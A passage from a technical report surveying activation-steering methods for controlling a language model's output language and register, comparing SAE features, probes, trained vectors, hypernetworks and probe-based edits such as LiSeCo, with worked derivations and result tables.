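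But the failures can't be due to the model alone, because selected features did work in Llama. An SAE that reproduces the whole state badly may still contain one feature that points in a useful direction. Adding only that feature avoids the errors that come with the others. Wong and colleagues searched the same range of layers and strengths for the filtered and unfiltered versions, so those settings are unlikely to account for the gap between 68 and 11 percent.

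The settings may have mattered more in *CLaS-Bench*, which had SAEs for only five of Llama's 32 layers. Its discussion gives the best strength as 15, at layer 25, but its list of chosen settings gives 5. If the published scores come from the weaker setting, they may understate how well the method works. The benchmark also starts from questions in 32 languages, while the other studies in the table start only from English text.

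The successful results also have weaknesses. Chou and colleagues reached 93.8 percent for Japanese and 88.8 percent for Spanish, but they tried three features at each of 42 layers and reported the best results, so luck probably raised the figures somewhat. In Zwirner and colleagues' experiment, steering usually produced the right language, but the translations were much worse than when the prompt named the language. The BLEU score fell from 37.6 to 18.3 in German and from 24.1 to 8.2 in Japanese. On questions about an English passage, the same method produced German in only 38 percent of answers, compared with 80 percent for Spanish and 82 percent for Chinese.

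Choosing a few features can also fail completely for some languages. On short sentences from the Tatoeba collection, Wong and colleagues' method put 95 percent of Llama's outputs into Spanish but none into Czech, Turkish, Chinese or Dutch. Their overall averages for Llama leave out these four zeros. Including them lowers the average share of outputs in the target language from 67.7 to 61.3 percent. It lowers their main measure, that share multiplied by BLEU, from 23.4 to 21.7, just below the 22.2 for difference in means. On the same measure, the method still scored higher than difference in means in Gemma 3 4B (26.6 against 23.9) and about the same in Gemma 3 1B.

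All the single-feature and filtered results come from switching English text into other languages. Qian and Scherrer tried to switch the output to English with features but failed, and Wong and colleagues offer a possible reason. They found few features specific to English in Llama, and these were barely active. Removing the top two at a layer had almost no effect on how well the model predicted English text, whereas removing the top two for another language made predictions in that language clearly worse. If English is spread over many features that also carry general meaning, a few of them won't be enough to switch the output to English.

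### Why a direction that classifies well may steer badly

The probes in *CLaS-Bench* identified the language of a hidden state with over 99 percent accuracy from layer 14 of Llama onward, but steering with their weights at layer 20 put only 34 percent of answers into the target language. A direction that separates two languages well enough for classification won't necessarily move a hidden state to where the model processes it as the other language.

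Suppose that the average Spanish state lies at (4, 1) and the average English state at (0, 0). Within each language, the variance is 16 along the first coordinate and 0.04 along the second. The languages overlap heavily on the first coordinate, where a classifier would be right about 69 percent of the time. They hardly overlap on the second, and using it alone would give over 99 percent. The LDA direction is

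Σ_w⁻¹ (4, 1) = (4/16, 1/0.04) = (0.25, 25)

which points almost entirely along the second coordinate. If we scale it to the length of the mean difference, about 4.12, and add it to the average English state, the result is roughly (0.04, 4.12). The state has barely moved along the first coordinate, where most of the difference between the languages lies, and has gone four times too far along the second. Should the later layers rely on the first coordinate to choose the language, the output will stay in English. Adding the difference in means would have put the state exactly at the Spanish average.

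Redundant cues cause a similar problem for a probe. If two coordinates both identify the language, the probe can reach full accuracy with a large weight on one and a small weight on the other, and training does little to make the weights capture the whole difference. The benchmark's probes also learned to separate one language from a mixture of the others, so a probe for Romanian may capture what distinguishes Romanian from Italian more than what distinguishes it from English.

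A probe may also pick up information that the model doesn't use, so Srivastav tests the chosen direction by steering with it and by removing it. *AXBENCH* (2025), a benchmark for controlling language models, likewise gives separate scores for detecting a concept and for steering towards it.

The results for the probes and LDA fit this account. Answers steered with their vectors mostly stayed relevant, so the vectors did limited damage, but most answers also stayed in the original language. One probe vector for German turned a Spanish answer into "Existen varios Methodos efectivos", which is Spanish apart from a German-looking noun. The probes did work for some languages, with steering scores of 95.7 for English and 92.3 for Chinese, compared with 9.0 for Greek. *CLaS-Bench* suggests that methods trained on labels may overfit to peculiarities of the training text.

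LDA did much better in Wong and colleagues' experiment, where it put 62.3 percent of Llama's outputs into the target language. The models and tasks differed, but the amount of data may also have mattered. If each sentence contributed one average state, 100 sentence pairs would be far too few to estimate how states vary in 4,096 dimensions, and Σ_w would have no inverse. A common remedy is to add a constant to the diagonal of Σ_w before inverting it. As the constant grows, the LDA direction approaches the difference in means.

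## Training a vector or a network that produces one

Gradient descent can optimize a vector for its effect on the output text. Averaging hidden states and fitting a probe both produce a vector without measuring that effect. The same kind of training can also produce a network that generates a new vector for each request.

### Learning a vector through a frozen model

The researcher starts with a vector v close to zero, adds it to the hidden states at a chosen layer, and runs the model on examples of the wanted output, such as French answers to English questions. The loss is

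L(v) = −(1/N) Σ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁; v) + λ‖v‖²

where xₜ is a token of the example text and N is the number of tokens. The first term falls when the steered model gives the example's tokens a higher probability. The second is a norm penalty, which discourages long vectors, and λ sets its weight. Backpropagation, the standard procedure for training neural networks, works out how a small change in each entry of v would change the loss. An optimiser then adjusts v slightly and repeats the process, while the model's own weights stay frozen. *Learning to Steer, Steering to See*, for example, a 2026 paper on trainable vectors, uses one such offset per steered layer and keeps it the same in every context.

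The choice between "The" and "Le" shows why the penalty is useful. Suppose these are the only two tokens and the vector acts just before the unembedding. If u is the unembedding row for "Le" minus the row for "The", the probability of "Le" is p = σ(u·(h + v)). Without the penalty, each step of gradient descent is

v ← v + η(1 − p)u

where η is the step size. With u = (2, 0), η = 1 and both tokens equally likely at the start, the first step gives v = (1, 0) and raises p from 0.5 to 0.88. The second gives about (1.24, 0) and 0.92. The steps keep shrinking, but p never reaches 1, so the vector never stops growing. With λ = 0.1, it settles at a length of about 1.06, where p is 0.89.

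*SALSA* (2026), which trains vectors for a frozen speech-language model, limits the change in another way, using an update that keeps each steered state at its original length.

Averaging needs source and target examples but only one forward pass through each. Training can use target examples alone, but it needs repeated forward and backward passes. Training also sets the vector's length, whereas an averaged vector needs a separate search for α.

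### Turning a base model into an assistant

*Post-training is not necessary for consistent assistant behavior from base models*, a post on LessWrong, describes vectors that made Qwen3-4B-Base behave like a chat assistant. Each of the model's 36 layers had its own vector, with about 92,000 trained numbers in total. Some runs used three vectors per layer (after attention, after the MLP and at the end of the layer), which tripled the total. The loss covered both sides of each example conversation. Training took between 15 minutes and about three hours on a consumer graphics card.

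The experimenter did 11 runs, each with 100, 1,250, 5,000 or 20,000 conversations. Two runs produced gibberish. One used 20,000 conversations and fixed the length of every vector at 1. The same fixed length worked with 5,000 conversations, though fixing the length usually gave worse results than penalizing the norm. The other failed run used a norm penalty 20,000 times weaker than in most runs and also started from much larger vectors, so it's unclear which change caused the gibberish.

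Claude Haiku 4.5 graded the remaining nine runs on 25 tasks for instruction following, helpfulness, coherence and ending each turn properly. The best runs scored close to the instruction-tuned version of the model and fell short mainly in ending their turns. Scores were about half a point lower with one injection point per layer than with three, but with so few tasks, that gap is weak evidence. The grades also did not always match the experimenter's impression of the runs.

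More training data did not clearly help. With one set of vectors trained on 1,250 conversations and applied at 1.5 times its trained strength, the model could typically get through six to eight exchanges before it began writing the user's turns itself. With vectors trained on 20,000 conversations, the model was worse at ending its turn. This might be because the later conversations in the dataset had a different structure, but a training run on shuffled data did not give much better results.

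Most of the vectors had a length of 0.5 or less, while the hidden states they changed had lengths of 400 to 1,000 after the first few layers. The relative change ρ was therefore about 0.1 percent at each injection point, so the effect must have built up over many layers.

At around three times the trained strength, the answers were in Spanish, although nobody had trained the vectors to produce it. At the lower end of this range the answers were coherent, and at the upper end they were almost identical for every prompt. The post gives no count of how often this happened, but the result shows that trained vectors can change the output language of a 4-billion-parameter base model. This is a reason to check the language of every output when testing a register vector at high strength.

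### Training without a target

An earlier method needs no examples of the wanted output. Mack and Turner (2024), in *Mechanistically Eliciting Latent Behaviors in Language Models*, trained vectors to cause as much change as possible further up the network. In a simple form, the objective is to

maximise Σₜ ‖hₜ(v) − hₜ(0)‖², with ‖v‖ = R

where hₜ(v) is the state of token t at a later layer after the researcher has added v at an earlier one. Different random starting points lead to different vectors. If R is too small, little happens, and if it is too large, the model writes gibberish. In between, some trained vectors produced fluent text of a new kind, while random vectors of the same length mostly led to rephrasings of the usual answer.

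Seven of 32 vectors trained on Qwen-1.8B, a base model, made it reason step by step. All 32 were trained with a single prompt, which asked for the product of two sums and included a worked example that gave the answer without any reasoning. One of the seven raised accuracy on the same question with other numbers from 11 to 63 percent. The model evidently could already do the arithmetic, and the vector changed how it answered. One prompt was enough for the effect to carry over to new numbers, but the wording of the question stayed almost the same.

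Mack and Turner also trained adapters, which are small changes to the MLP weights of one layer. An adapter can add a different vector at each token, but strictly speaking it is not activation steering because it alters the weights. One adapter made the model reason in Portuguese consistently, even when the numbers in the problem changed, but the reasoning was wrong. When asked to multiply 8 + 2 by 9 + 1, the model added 8 and 9 and answered 17. Mack and Turner found the Portuguese adapter by chance, so getting a particular language with this method would require training many vectors or adapters and searching through the results.

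### A network that writes the vector

A trained vector serves only the purpose it was trained for. Subramani points out that a frozen model could serve many tasks if an encoder turned each task's input into a steering vector. In *HYPERSTEER*, Sun, Baskaran and colleagues (2025) built a network of this kind for the instruction-tuned versions of Gemma-2-2B and 9B. It is a hypernetwork, meaning its output serves as parameters for another network.

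The hypernetwork starts as a copy of the main model with some later layers removed. It reads a steering prompt, such as "Output using C/C++ programming syntax". In the best version, it also attends to the main model's hidden states for the user's prompt. A small MLP turns the hypernetwork's last hidden state into a vector, which is added to every token's hidden state at layer 20. During training, the loss rewards text that follows both prompts, and only the hypernetwork is updated.

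The tests came from *AXBENCH*. A judge model scored each answer from 0 to 2 on how well it followed the user's prompt, how well it followed the steering prompt, and how fluent it was. The table shows the harmonic mean of the three scores. "Seen" steering prompts appeared in the training data, but the user prompts were always new.

| Method | 2B, seen | 2B, unseen | 9B, seen | 9B, unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
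| Request in the prompt | 0.731 | 0.762 | 1.075 | 1.091 |
| HyperSteer, reading both prompts | 0.742 | 0.608 | 1.091 | 0.934 |
| HyperSteer, reading the steering prompt only | 0.512 | 0.373 | 0.751 | 0.633 |
| One trained vector per concept (ReFT-r1) | 0.509 | – | 0.630 | – |
| Difference in means | 0.178 | – | 0.322 | – |

On *AXBENCH*, training a vector for each concept worked far better than difference in means. This may not hold for language, because difference in means did well on *CLaS-Bench* and the *AXBENCH* concepts are much more varied. They come from descriptions of SAE features, and the results don't include separate scores for language or register.

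HyperSteer did as well as an ordinary request on steering prompts it had seen in training, but worse on new ones. The new prompts came from the same collection of descriptions, so a different kind of prompt would be a harder test. Performance on unseen prompts rose roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of training prompts, which ranged from 10 to about 16,000. A network trained on a few dozen languages and registers would therefore have little to generalise from.

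Giving the network the user's prompt as input raised the unseen score from 0.373 to 0.608 in the smaller model. The prompt may matter less for language than for other properties, since Qian and Scherrer's fixed vector switched translations to English regardless of the sentence.

Later hypernetworks vary the design. *VISTA* (2026) uses only 2.4 million parameters to produce one vector per user for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, based on values inferred from the user's survey answers. FLAS, which *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026) tests alongside HyperSteer, learns which way to move a hidden state from each point in the space, so the change depends on where the state starts.

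### A vector in place of a written plan

HyperSteer adds its vector at every token, whereas *PILOT* (Zheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) places one at a single position before the answer. This makes *PILOT* the closest match to this report's definition of a plan vector. It is meant to let small models benefit from a larger model's advice without consulting the larger model each time.

DeepSeek-V3.1 first wrote short strategy hints for problems that the small model had got wrong. A hint was kept only if the small model reached the right answer when given the question and the hint, but not when given the hint alone. The frozen small model then processed the question and the hint together, and its hidden states at one layer, averaged over the hint's tokens, became the target, z*.

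Next they trained an adapter to predict this state from the question alone. The first phase minimised

1 − cos(ẑ, z*)

where ẑ is the predicted vector. The second phase added the usual loss on correct solutions. When the model runs, the program appends a placeholder token to the question and replaces its hidden state with ẑ at the chosen layer. It scales ẑ to match the typical length of the question's hidden states, with a learned multiplier. Every token of the answer can then attend to the placeholder.

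The table gives the percentage of problems solved by two Qwen2.5 models.

| Method | 1.5B, maths | 1.5B, code | 7B, maths | 7B, code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 43.2 | 46.3 | 71.0 | 71.3 |
| Averaged steering vector | 43.8 | 43.9 | 71.6 | 69.5 |
| Fine-tuning with LoRA | 47.2 | 50.1 | 72.8 | 75.7 |
| Hint from DeepSeek in the prompt | – | – | 72.6 | 73.3 |
| PILOT | 52.1 | 56.3 | 75.2 | 77.4 |

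LoRA, which fine-tunes a model by training a small number of added weights, used the same training problems. PILOT also beat the written hints, but that comparison is uneven because PILOT's adapter had also trained on correct solutions. A fairer comparison is with a 7-billion-parameter model that Zheng and colleagues fine-tuned to write its own hint before solving the problem. That model scored 72.2 in maths and 70.8 in code.

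Replacing the adapter with one learned vector for all questions kept about half of the smaller model's gain in maths and 40 percent of its gain in code. The rest depended on fitting the vector to each question. Without matching the vector's length to its surroundings, the 7B model's score in code fell from 77.4 to 73.2.

All of these tests measure reasoning. Zheng and colleagues scored whether the answers were correct and did not try to control language, register or length. Their results show that one edited state can improve a long answer, but they don't show whether the model keeps using that state when it generates later tokens or whether the state only helps it start well.

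The recipe would be easy to adapt to output language and register. The frozen model could read each question with the instruction "Answer in formal French", and the average state of the instruction's tokens would be the target. Because the instruction is the same for every question, a single learned vector might be enough.

### Models trained to follow a plan

An ordinary model is not trained to use a vector supplied from outside. Some researchers instead train the model and its plan together, so that the text depends on the plan from the start.

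An early example is Time Control, by Wang, Durmus and colleagues (2022), in *Language Modeling via Stochastic Processes*. An encoder turns each sentence into a vector of 8 to 32 numbers. Training arranges the vectors of a document along a Brownian bridge, a random path between two fixed ends. At time t out of T, the vector has

mean (1 − t/T)z₀ + (t/T)z_T and variance t(T − t)/T

where z₀ and z_T are the two ends. A fine-tuned GPT-2 then writes each sentence with the matching vector as an extra input.

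The original results came from code that did not follow the path when it generated text. In the corrected version, repeating the first vector throughout often worked as well as or better than following the path. When the researchers forced the model to write long restaurant-booking dialogues, the lengths of the speakers' turns were off by 82 percent with plain GPT-2, 22 percent with the best path and 9 percent with the best constant vector. The vector did not set a requested length, and the score only measured how closely the turns resembled those in the training dialogues.

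In latent thought models, the plan enters at every layer. Kong, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Thought Models with Variational Bayes Inference-Time Computation*, gave each layer its own set of plan vectors, which the text reads through cross-attention. No encoder produces them. For each text, the program fits a distribution q over the plan z by gradient ascent, typically in 16 or 64 steps, on

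E[log p(x | z)] − KL(q(z) ‖ p(z))

The first term rewards plans from which the model can predict the text x. The second keeps q close to a standard normal distribution p, much as a norm penalty keeps a steering vector short. To continue a prompt, the program fits the plan to the prompt and then generates as usual.

These models have only 38 to 76 million parameters, but when continuing a prompt, the largest scored 0.974 on a measure of similarity to human text, compared with 0.955 for GPT-2-Medium. In one 12-layer model, the plan vectors were enough to reconstruct over 95 percent of a text's tokens. The vectors must therefore contain information about the text's form, but Kong and colleagues did not identify a part that controls form alone. The training text was a copy of GPT-2's web data, which is mostly English, so the models are poorly suited to testing control of the output language.

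STAR-LDM puts the whole plan before the text. Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Stop-Think-AutoRegress*, built it on GPT-2 Large. After reading a prompt, the model starts from random noise and refines it in 50 steps into a sentence embedding of what should come next. A small network turns the embedding into eight vectors, and the model reads these before it writes the continuation. During the refinement, a classifier can pull the plan z towards a property y:

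∇ log p(z) + s ∇ log p(y | z)

The first part points towards plausible plans, the second towards plans with the property, and s is the strength. This worked for sentiment and toxicity, and it balanced control and fluency better than a method that fine-tunes separate language models as guides.

Register would probably be harder to set. Lovelace and colleagues describe the embeddings as capturing meaning while ignoring shallow differences in wording, and many of those differences separate formal sentences from informal ones. When they supplied the embedding of the true continuation, the words that gained most in probability were content words such as "gold fish" and "funnel". A simple first test would be to train a classifier on embeddings of the same sentences in two registers, because a classifier that can't tell the registers apart can't guide the plan towards either.

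The largest of these models is Mancelle-3B, from Castillo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Steerable by Design*. During training, a separate encoder receives a list of features, drawn from 844 groups of SAE features, that are present or absent in the next segment of text. The main model reads the encoder's output through a channel it can't write to. When it generates text, the model renews the plan for each segment by predicting that segment's features itself, and the user steers by mixing in the features they want.

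On *AXBENCH* concepts, steering was stronger in Mancelle-3B than in a Pythia model of similar size steered by prompting, LoRA or averaged vectors. It was stronger still in a Pythia model fine-tuned on the same steered conversations with the request in its prompt. Mancelle-3B's separate steering channel held up better, though, against prompts written to cancel the steering. The main tests did not measure language or register separately.

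### Data, compute and overfitting

The approaches differ enormously in cost, and none of them comes with a proper test of language or register.

| Approach | Trained parameters | Training material | Evidence on output form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant vectors | 92,000–276,000 | 100–20,000 conversations | Spanish, by accident |
| Unsupervised training | One vector or small adapter | One prompt | Portuguese, by accident |
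| HyperSteer | Most of a copy of the main model | About 16,000 steering prompts, each with 72 user prompts | No separate score |
| PILOT, 1.5B | 7.1 million | 1,103 maths or 204 code problems | None |
| Time Control | GPT-2 and a small encoder | Documents of one type | Length only |
| STAR-LDM | 956 million | 16 billion tokens | None |
| Mancelle-3B | About 3 billion | 500 billion tokens, with repeats | No separate score |

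Models with a built-in plan are the hardest to justify for controlling output form, because they require training a new model, and small ones trained on limited data write worse than the best open models of the same size. For Mancelle-3B, labelling the text took 5 to 10 percent of the compute, even though the training repeated the same data nearly ten times. Castillo and colleagues estimate that labelling enough text to train without repetition would take about half as much compute as the training itself.

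A single vector takes little compute to train, but it can overfit. Subramani and colleagues found vectors that could each make GPT-2 reproduce an exact sentence, so one vector can encode much more than a choice of language. If all the French examples are recipes, training can lower the loss by making words such as "beurre" and "four" more likely, and the steered model may then mention cooking in an answer about tax. Averaging can also pick up the topic of the examples, but it doesn't optimise for such shortcuts. Varied examples, a norm penalty and a separate set of prompts for deciding when to stop training should all help. More examples of the same kind may not, since PILOT's smaller model did slightly worse in maths when Zheng and colleagues trained it on the full dataset than on the filtered 15 percent.

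Training a vector adds little for a language such as French, where difference in means already works. It is more promising for languages such as Georgian and Maltese, in which Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct usually answered when asked but seldom did when steered with an averaged vector. A researcher could collect the model's answers to requests for Georgian, remove the requests, and train a vector to make those answers likely. If the trained vector worked at the layer where the averaged one had failed, averaging would be the cause of the failure. If it failed too, a single vector at that layer would probably not be enough.

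## Choosing where and how strongly to inject

To use a steering vector, an experimenter must choose the layer or layers, the tokens, the strength, and whether every token gets the same shift or one that depends on its current activation. These choices interact, so a strength that works at one layer may have no effect at another or ruin the text.

### One layer or several

An edit at one layer carries forward into later layers through the residual stream, so editing one layer is often enough. Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, searched for the best layer for seven behaviours, such as flattery and refusal, in four instruction-tuned models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. The best layers were at most four layers apart within each model but differed more between models. They lay 35 to 52 percent of the way through the two Llama models and Mistral, and 63 to 70 percent through Qwen2.5. Even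 the relative depth of the best layer in one model is therefore a poor guide to the best layer in another.

Editing several layers can work better than editing one, but adding the full difference-in-means vector at each layer can overshoot. Each vector covers the whole gap between the two languages at its layer, including any part that an earlier edit has already closed. If the gap is 4 at each of three successive layers and each edit carries forward unchanged, adding all three vectors moves the state by 12, three times the intended distance. The experimenter has to use a smaller α or work out how much of the gap remains at each layer and add only that.

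### Which tokens to edit

The vector can be added at the last prompt token, all the prompt tokens, the generated tokens, or all tokens in both the prompt and the output. With generated tokens only, if the program starts adding the vector after the first word has been generated, the answer may well begin with "The", and the vector then has to counteract text that is already in English.

The choice of tokens also changes the range of useful strengths. *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (2026) compares four options with difference-in-means vectors and sets a different maximum strength for each:

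| Tokens edited | Maximum α, Gemma | Maximum α, Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Last prompt token | 50 | 80 |
| All generated tokens | 50 | 80 |
| All prompt tokens | 5 | 5 |
| All tokens | 3 | 3 |

These are the largest strengths tested, not measured breaking points. Still, the maximum for steering only the last prompt token is 17 to 27 times the maximum for steering every token. A strength taken from a study that steers every token may therefore be too weak for a plan vector applied at one token, and someone who uses it could easily conclude that plan vectors don't work.

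Most methods that edit many tokens apply the same strength to all of them. *Steer Like the LLM* (2026) argues that an instruction in the prompt changes some tokens' states more than others. Its method fits a separate strength for each token, so that the steered states come as close as possible to those the instruction would have produced.

### Strength relative to the hidden state

The attention and MLP parts of a layer rescale the hidden state to a standard length before they use it, so they respond mainly to its direction. A vector of fixed length turns a short state more than a long one. For example, a perpendicular vector of length 5 turns a state of length 10 by about 27 degrees, but a state of length 500 by only 0.6 degrees. *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition* (2026) reports that shrinking the steered state back to its original length made little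 difference to the results, which fits this explanation.

Hidden states also differ greatly in length. *Angular Steering* (2025) reports that the length grows roughly exponentially with depth in every model tested, and at different rates even within one model family. *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (2026) reports that it also grows with model size. An α of 5 is therefore meaningful only if one knows the lengths of the vector and the state.

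To make strengths comparable, Raj reports the size of each edit relative to the average state at that layer:

η = |α| m / r

where m is the length of the vector and r is the average length of the hidden state. This is close to the ratio ρ that Srivastav uses. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) goes further and scales every edit to the current token's own state:

h′ = h + α‖h‖ v/‖v‖

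Here α = 0.1 always means an edit one tenth as long as the state. The choice between the average length and the token's own length matters most in Gemma. *A Geometric Account* measured the state's length at the last prompt token and found that, in the middle and later layers, it varies little between texts in Llama and Qwen models but much more in Gemma models, so a vector of fixed length may be a large edit for one Gemma prompt and a small one for the next.

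The gap between the two sets of examples is another useful yardstick. *FearCaut-Qwen* (2026), which steers a vision-language model with emotion vectors, gives typical state lengths of 244 to 391 at three late layers and differences in means of only 33 to 59. An edit as long as the state would have been about seven times any contrast in the data. As an example within those ranges, take a state of length 300 and a gap of 45. An edit that closes the gap exactly has three different strengths, depending on the unit:

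| What α multiplies | α for one full gap |
|---|---|
| The difference in means at its natural length | 1 |
| The same vector, scaled to length 1 | 45 |
| The length of the hidden state | 0.15 |

Edits of the same size relative to the state can have different effects at different layers. *Look Before You Steer* (2026) multiplies its coefficients by the typical state length at the injection layer. In a 2-billion-parameter model, this length was about 75 at layer 22 and 188 at layer 24, so the same coefficients produced an edit 2.5 times larger at layer 24. Relative to the state, the edits were the same size at both layers, but the text became incoherent at layer 24. One possible reason is that so few layers remained to correct the state. Relative size makes settings easier to compare and report, but each layer still needs its own test.

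### Fixed and state-dependent steps

A fixed step pushes a state that is already French as hard as one that is clearly English. A state-dependent method first measures where the state lies along the steering direction. With v̂ as the vector scaled to length 1, this position is z = h·v̂. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) compares a fixed step with two methods that leave a state alone once z has passed a boundary m. One moves every other state to a target position s:

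h′ = h + (s − z)v̂

The other reflects it across the boundary:

h′ = h + 2(m − z)v̂

Suppose English states lie around 0 and French ones around 10, with m = 5 and s = 10. A fixed step of 10 moves a state at 2 to 12, the target method moves it to 10, and reflection moves it to 8. The fixed step moves a state at 9 to 19, overshooting the French range, while the other two methods leave it at 9.

A state-dependent step also prevents overcorrection when editing several layers. If the first edit has closed the gap, the method adds nothing at the next layer.

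### The smallest edit that satisfies a probe

Linear Semantic Control (LiSeCo; Cheng and Amo Alonso, 2024) sets the size of the steering step using a probe trained for each layer. During generation, it computes the probe's probability at each edited layer and changes the state only if that probability is outside a chosen range. It then makes the smallest change that brings the probability back into that range.

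The formula follows from a short derivation. Let x be the hidden state and let the probe give the target language the probability σ(w·x), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). (If the probe has a constant b, it is added to w·x throughout.) The edit θ has to satisfy

σ(w·(x + θ)) = p

Solving σ(z) = p gives z = log(p/(1 − p)), with the natural logarithm, so

w·θ = log(p/(1 − p)) − w·x

Any θ is the sum of a part along w and a part perpendicular to it. The perpendicular part makes the edit longer without changing w·θ, so the shortest edit has none. That leaves θ = cw for some number c. Then w·θ = c‖w‖², and

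θ = ((log(p/(1 − p)) − w·x) / ‖w‖²) w

For example, let w = (3, 4), w·x = −2 and p = 0.9. The probe's initial probability is about 0.12. Since log 9 is about 2.20 and ‖w‖² is 25, c is about (2.20 + 2)/25 = 0.168, and the edit is about (0.504, 0.672). The edit adds 3 × 0.504 + 4 × 0.672 = 4.20 to w·x, which raises it from −2 to 2.20 and the probability to 0.9.

The formula in Michaelov and colleagues' paper on language steering has log(1/p − 1) in place of log(p/(1 − p)), which has the same size but the opposite sign. In the example, the printed formula would give an edit of about (−0.02, −0.03) and a probability of 0.1. This is probably a misprint and not an error in the code, because Cheng and Amo Alonso's paper has the same sign as the derivation above and LiSeCo did switch languages in the later experiments.

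The probability p is an unintuitive way to set the strength of the edit. Raising it from 0.9999 to 0.99999999 only doubles log(p/(1 − p)), from 9.2 to 18.4. The length of w also matters. If training had made w twice as long in the example, w·x would be −4 and the edit for the same p would have a length of 0.62 instead of 0.84. A probe that separates two languages almost perfectly tends to have a long w, because training keeps lowering its loss by making it more confident. With such a probe, even p = 0.9 may put a state barely past the boundary, which would explain why extreme values of p work best in practice.

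LiSeCo guarantees only the probe's output on the edited state, not the language of the text. Cheng and Amo Alonso trained English–Spanish probes on 80 percent of about 2,000 parallel sentences. They steered all layers after the eighth because editing several layers worked better than editing one, and it was best to leave the first few unedited. They then tested the same probes on 100 samples each of other kinds of English text. The table gives the average probability that the output was Spanish, according to a separate language classifier.

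| Type of text | Llama-3-8B | Mistral-7B | Gemma-2-2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similar to the probes' training text | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.91 |
| Poems | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.82 |
| European Parliament proceedings | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.61 |
| Computer code | 0.89 | 0.93 | 0.29 |

The two larger models did only slightly worse on unfamiliar text, and when given code they wrote the comments in Spanish. Gemma, the smallest model, did much worse and often wrote French or Portuguese. It also needed several tokens before it switched languages, whereas the other two tended to switch straight after the prompt. Gemma was the only small model tested, so its size and its model family are equally plausible explanations for these differences.

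### LiSeCo against difference in means

Michaelov and colleagues compared LiSeCo with difference in means, using the story task described earlier. They also tried a version of activation addition that subtracts the states for two language names, such as "English" and "हिन्दी" (Hindi). The probes and average states came from the last word of each of 997 parallel sentences.

The first search over settings used Llama 3.2 1B and covered all six directions between English, Spanish and Hindi. Each method was applied at one layer at a time, and also at all layers from a given one to the end. Difference in means and activation addition used strengths of 0.5, 1, 2, 4 and 8, where 1 is the natural length of the difference. For LiSeCo, the upper limit on the probability of the original language ranged from 10⁻¹ down to 10⁻⁵. Averaged over all settings, the best two methods were LiSeCo at several layers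 and difference in means at a single layer. LiSeCo worked best with a very low limit at all or most layers, and difference in means worked best with a strength of 1 at a single layer in the final third of the model.

The main test covered eight models and added Chinese, for twelve language pairs. Michaelov and colleagues kept difference in means at a strength of 1 and chose its layer separately for each model. LiSeCo edited every layer, with limits from 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻⁸. The score was adhered coherence, the share of outputs that passed all three tests of language, fluency and meaning.

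| Model | Better method | Best LiSeCo limit |
|---|---|---|
| BLOOM 7.1B | LiSeCo | 10⁻⁸ |
| Llama-3.1 8B | LiSeCo | 10⁻⁵ |
| Llama-3.2 3B | LiSeCo | 10⁻⁶ |
| Qwen-2.5 7B | LiSeCo | 10⁻⁸ |
| Tiny-Aya-Base | LiSeCo | 10⁻⁸ |
| Qwen-3 8B | No clear difference | 10⁻⁸ |
| EuroLLM 9B | Difference in means | 10⁻⁸ |
| Gemma-3 1B | Difference in means | 10⁻⁸ |

Five wins against two is weak evidence that LiSeCo is the better method in general. If each of these seven results were a coin toss, one method or the other would win at least five about 45 percent of the time. LiSeCo's convenience is a stronger point in its favour. With a single limit of 10⁻⁸ for all eight models, it still beat difference in means on the same five, even though difference in means had a layer chosen for each model. This robustness comes partly from the logarithm, since the limits in the main test correspond to values of log(p/(1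 − p)) that differ only by a factor of two.

The comparison also can't show that the state-dependent step caused the gain, because LiSeCo differed from the other method in the direction of the edit and the number of layers too. LiSeCo's direction is a probe's weights, which steered badly in *CLaS-Bench* when added at one layer with a fixed strength. One could isolate the step's effect by using the difference-in-means direction at every layer and moving each state only as far as the average for the target language. If this did better than LiSeCo, the probe would be the weak part of LiSeCo.

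The results also varied by language pair. LiSeCo could steer every model into English. The only other direction that worked in EuroLLM was English to Spanish, and Gemma showed the same pattern less strongly. For steering into Hindi, difference in means worked better than LiSeCo in Qwen-3, but LiSeCo worked better in the Llama models.

Michaelov and colleagues suggest that the asymmetry arises because the probe is trained on only two languages. A probe for English and Hindi splits the space of hidden states into two sides, and the states for every other language have to fall on one of them. If English takes up a large and distinct region, crossing into it reliably produces English, but crossing out of it may lead to a state that is neither English nor the target language. The French and Portuguese that Gemma-2-2B wrote in place of Spanish fit this explanation. If it is right, training a probe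 on many languages at once should reduce the asymmetry, which would be fairly easy to test. Another possibility is that the probe's direction isn't the one the model uses in these cases.

### Early layers or late ones

Studies conflict on the best layer for switching language. In *Compositional Multilingual and Behavioral Attribute Steering*, Kang, Gurgurov and colleagues (2026) tested difference-in-means vectors at four depths in Llama and Qwen models with 8 to 70 billion parameters. The earliest depth, about a fifth of the way through the model, was generally best, and the latest scored close to zero at every strength. Michaelov and colleagues found the final third of the layers best. Srivastav found that the best window of layers varied with the model, the language pair and the direction of the switch.

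Some of this comes from the units. Kang and colleagues scaled every vector to length 1 and used the same strengths, 1 to 8 in Llama and 10 to 80 in Qwen, at all depths. But the natural length of the language vectors grew sharply with depth in all four models. A strength of 8 could therefore be several times the gap between the languages at an early layer and a small fraction of it at a late one. Michaelov and colleagues kept the natural length, so a strength of 1 equalled the gap at any depth.

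*CLaS-Bench* supports this reading. It also uses vectors of length 1 and includes one of the same models, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. A strength of 1 was enough for a steering score above 80 at early layers, but later layers needed more, and a strength of 5 worked best around layer 20 of 32. Strong edits ruined the text at early layers but did little harm at late ones. So both early and fairly late layers can work in this model if the strength suits them, and the near-zero scores at Kang and colleagues' latest layer probably mean that the steering was too weak.

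The token position where the vector is recorded may add to the effect. Kang and colleagues recorded activations at the last token before the model's answer. In a chat template, this token is the same formatting marker in every language, so in the first layers its activations can differ between languages only through what attention has brought in from earlier tokens. This difference is small, and scaling it to length 1 enlarges it. Michaelov and colleagues recorded activations at the last word of a sentence, which differs between languages from the start.

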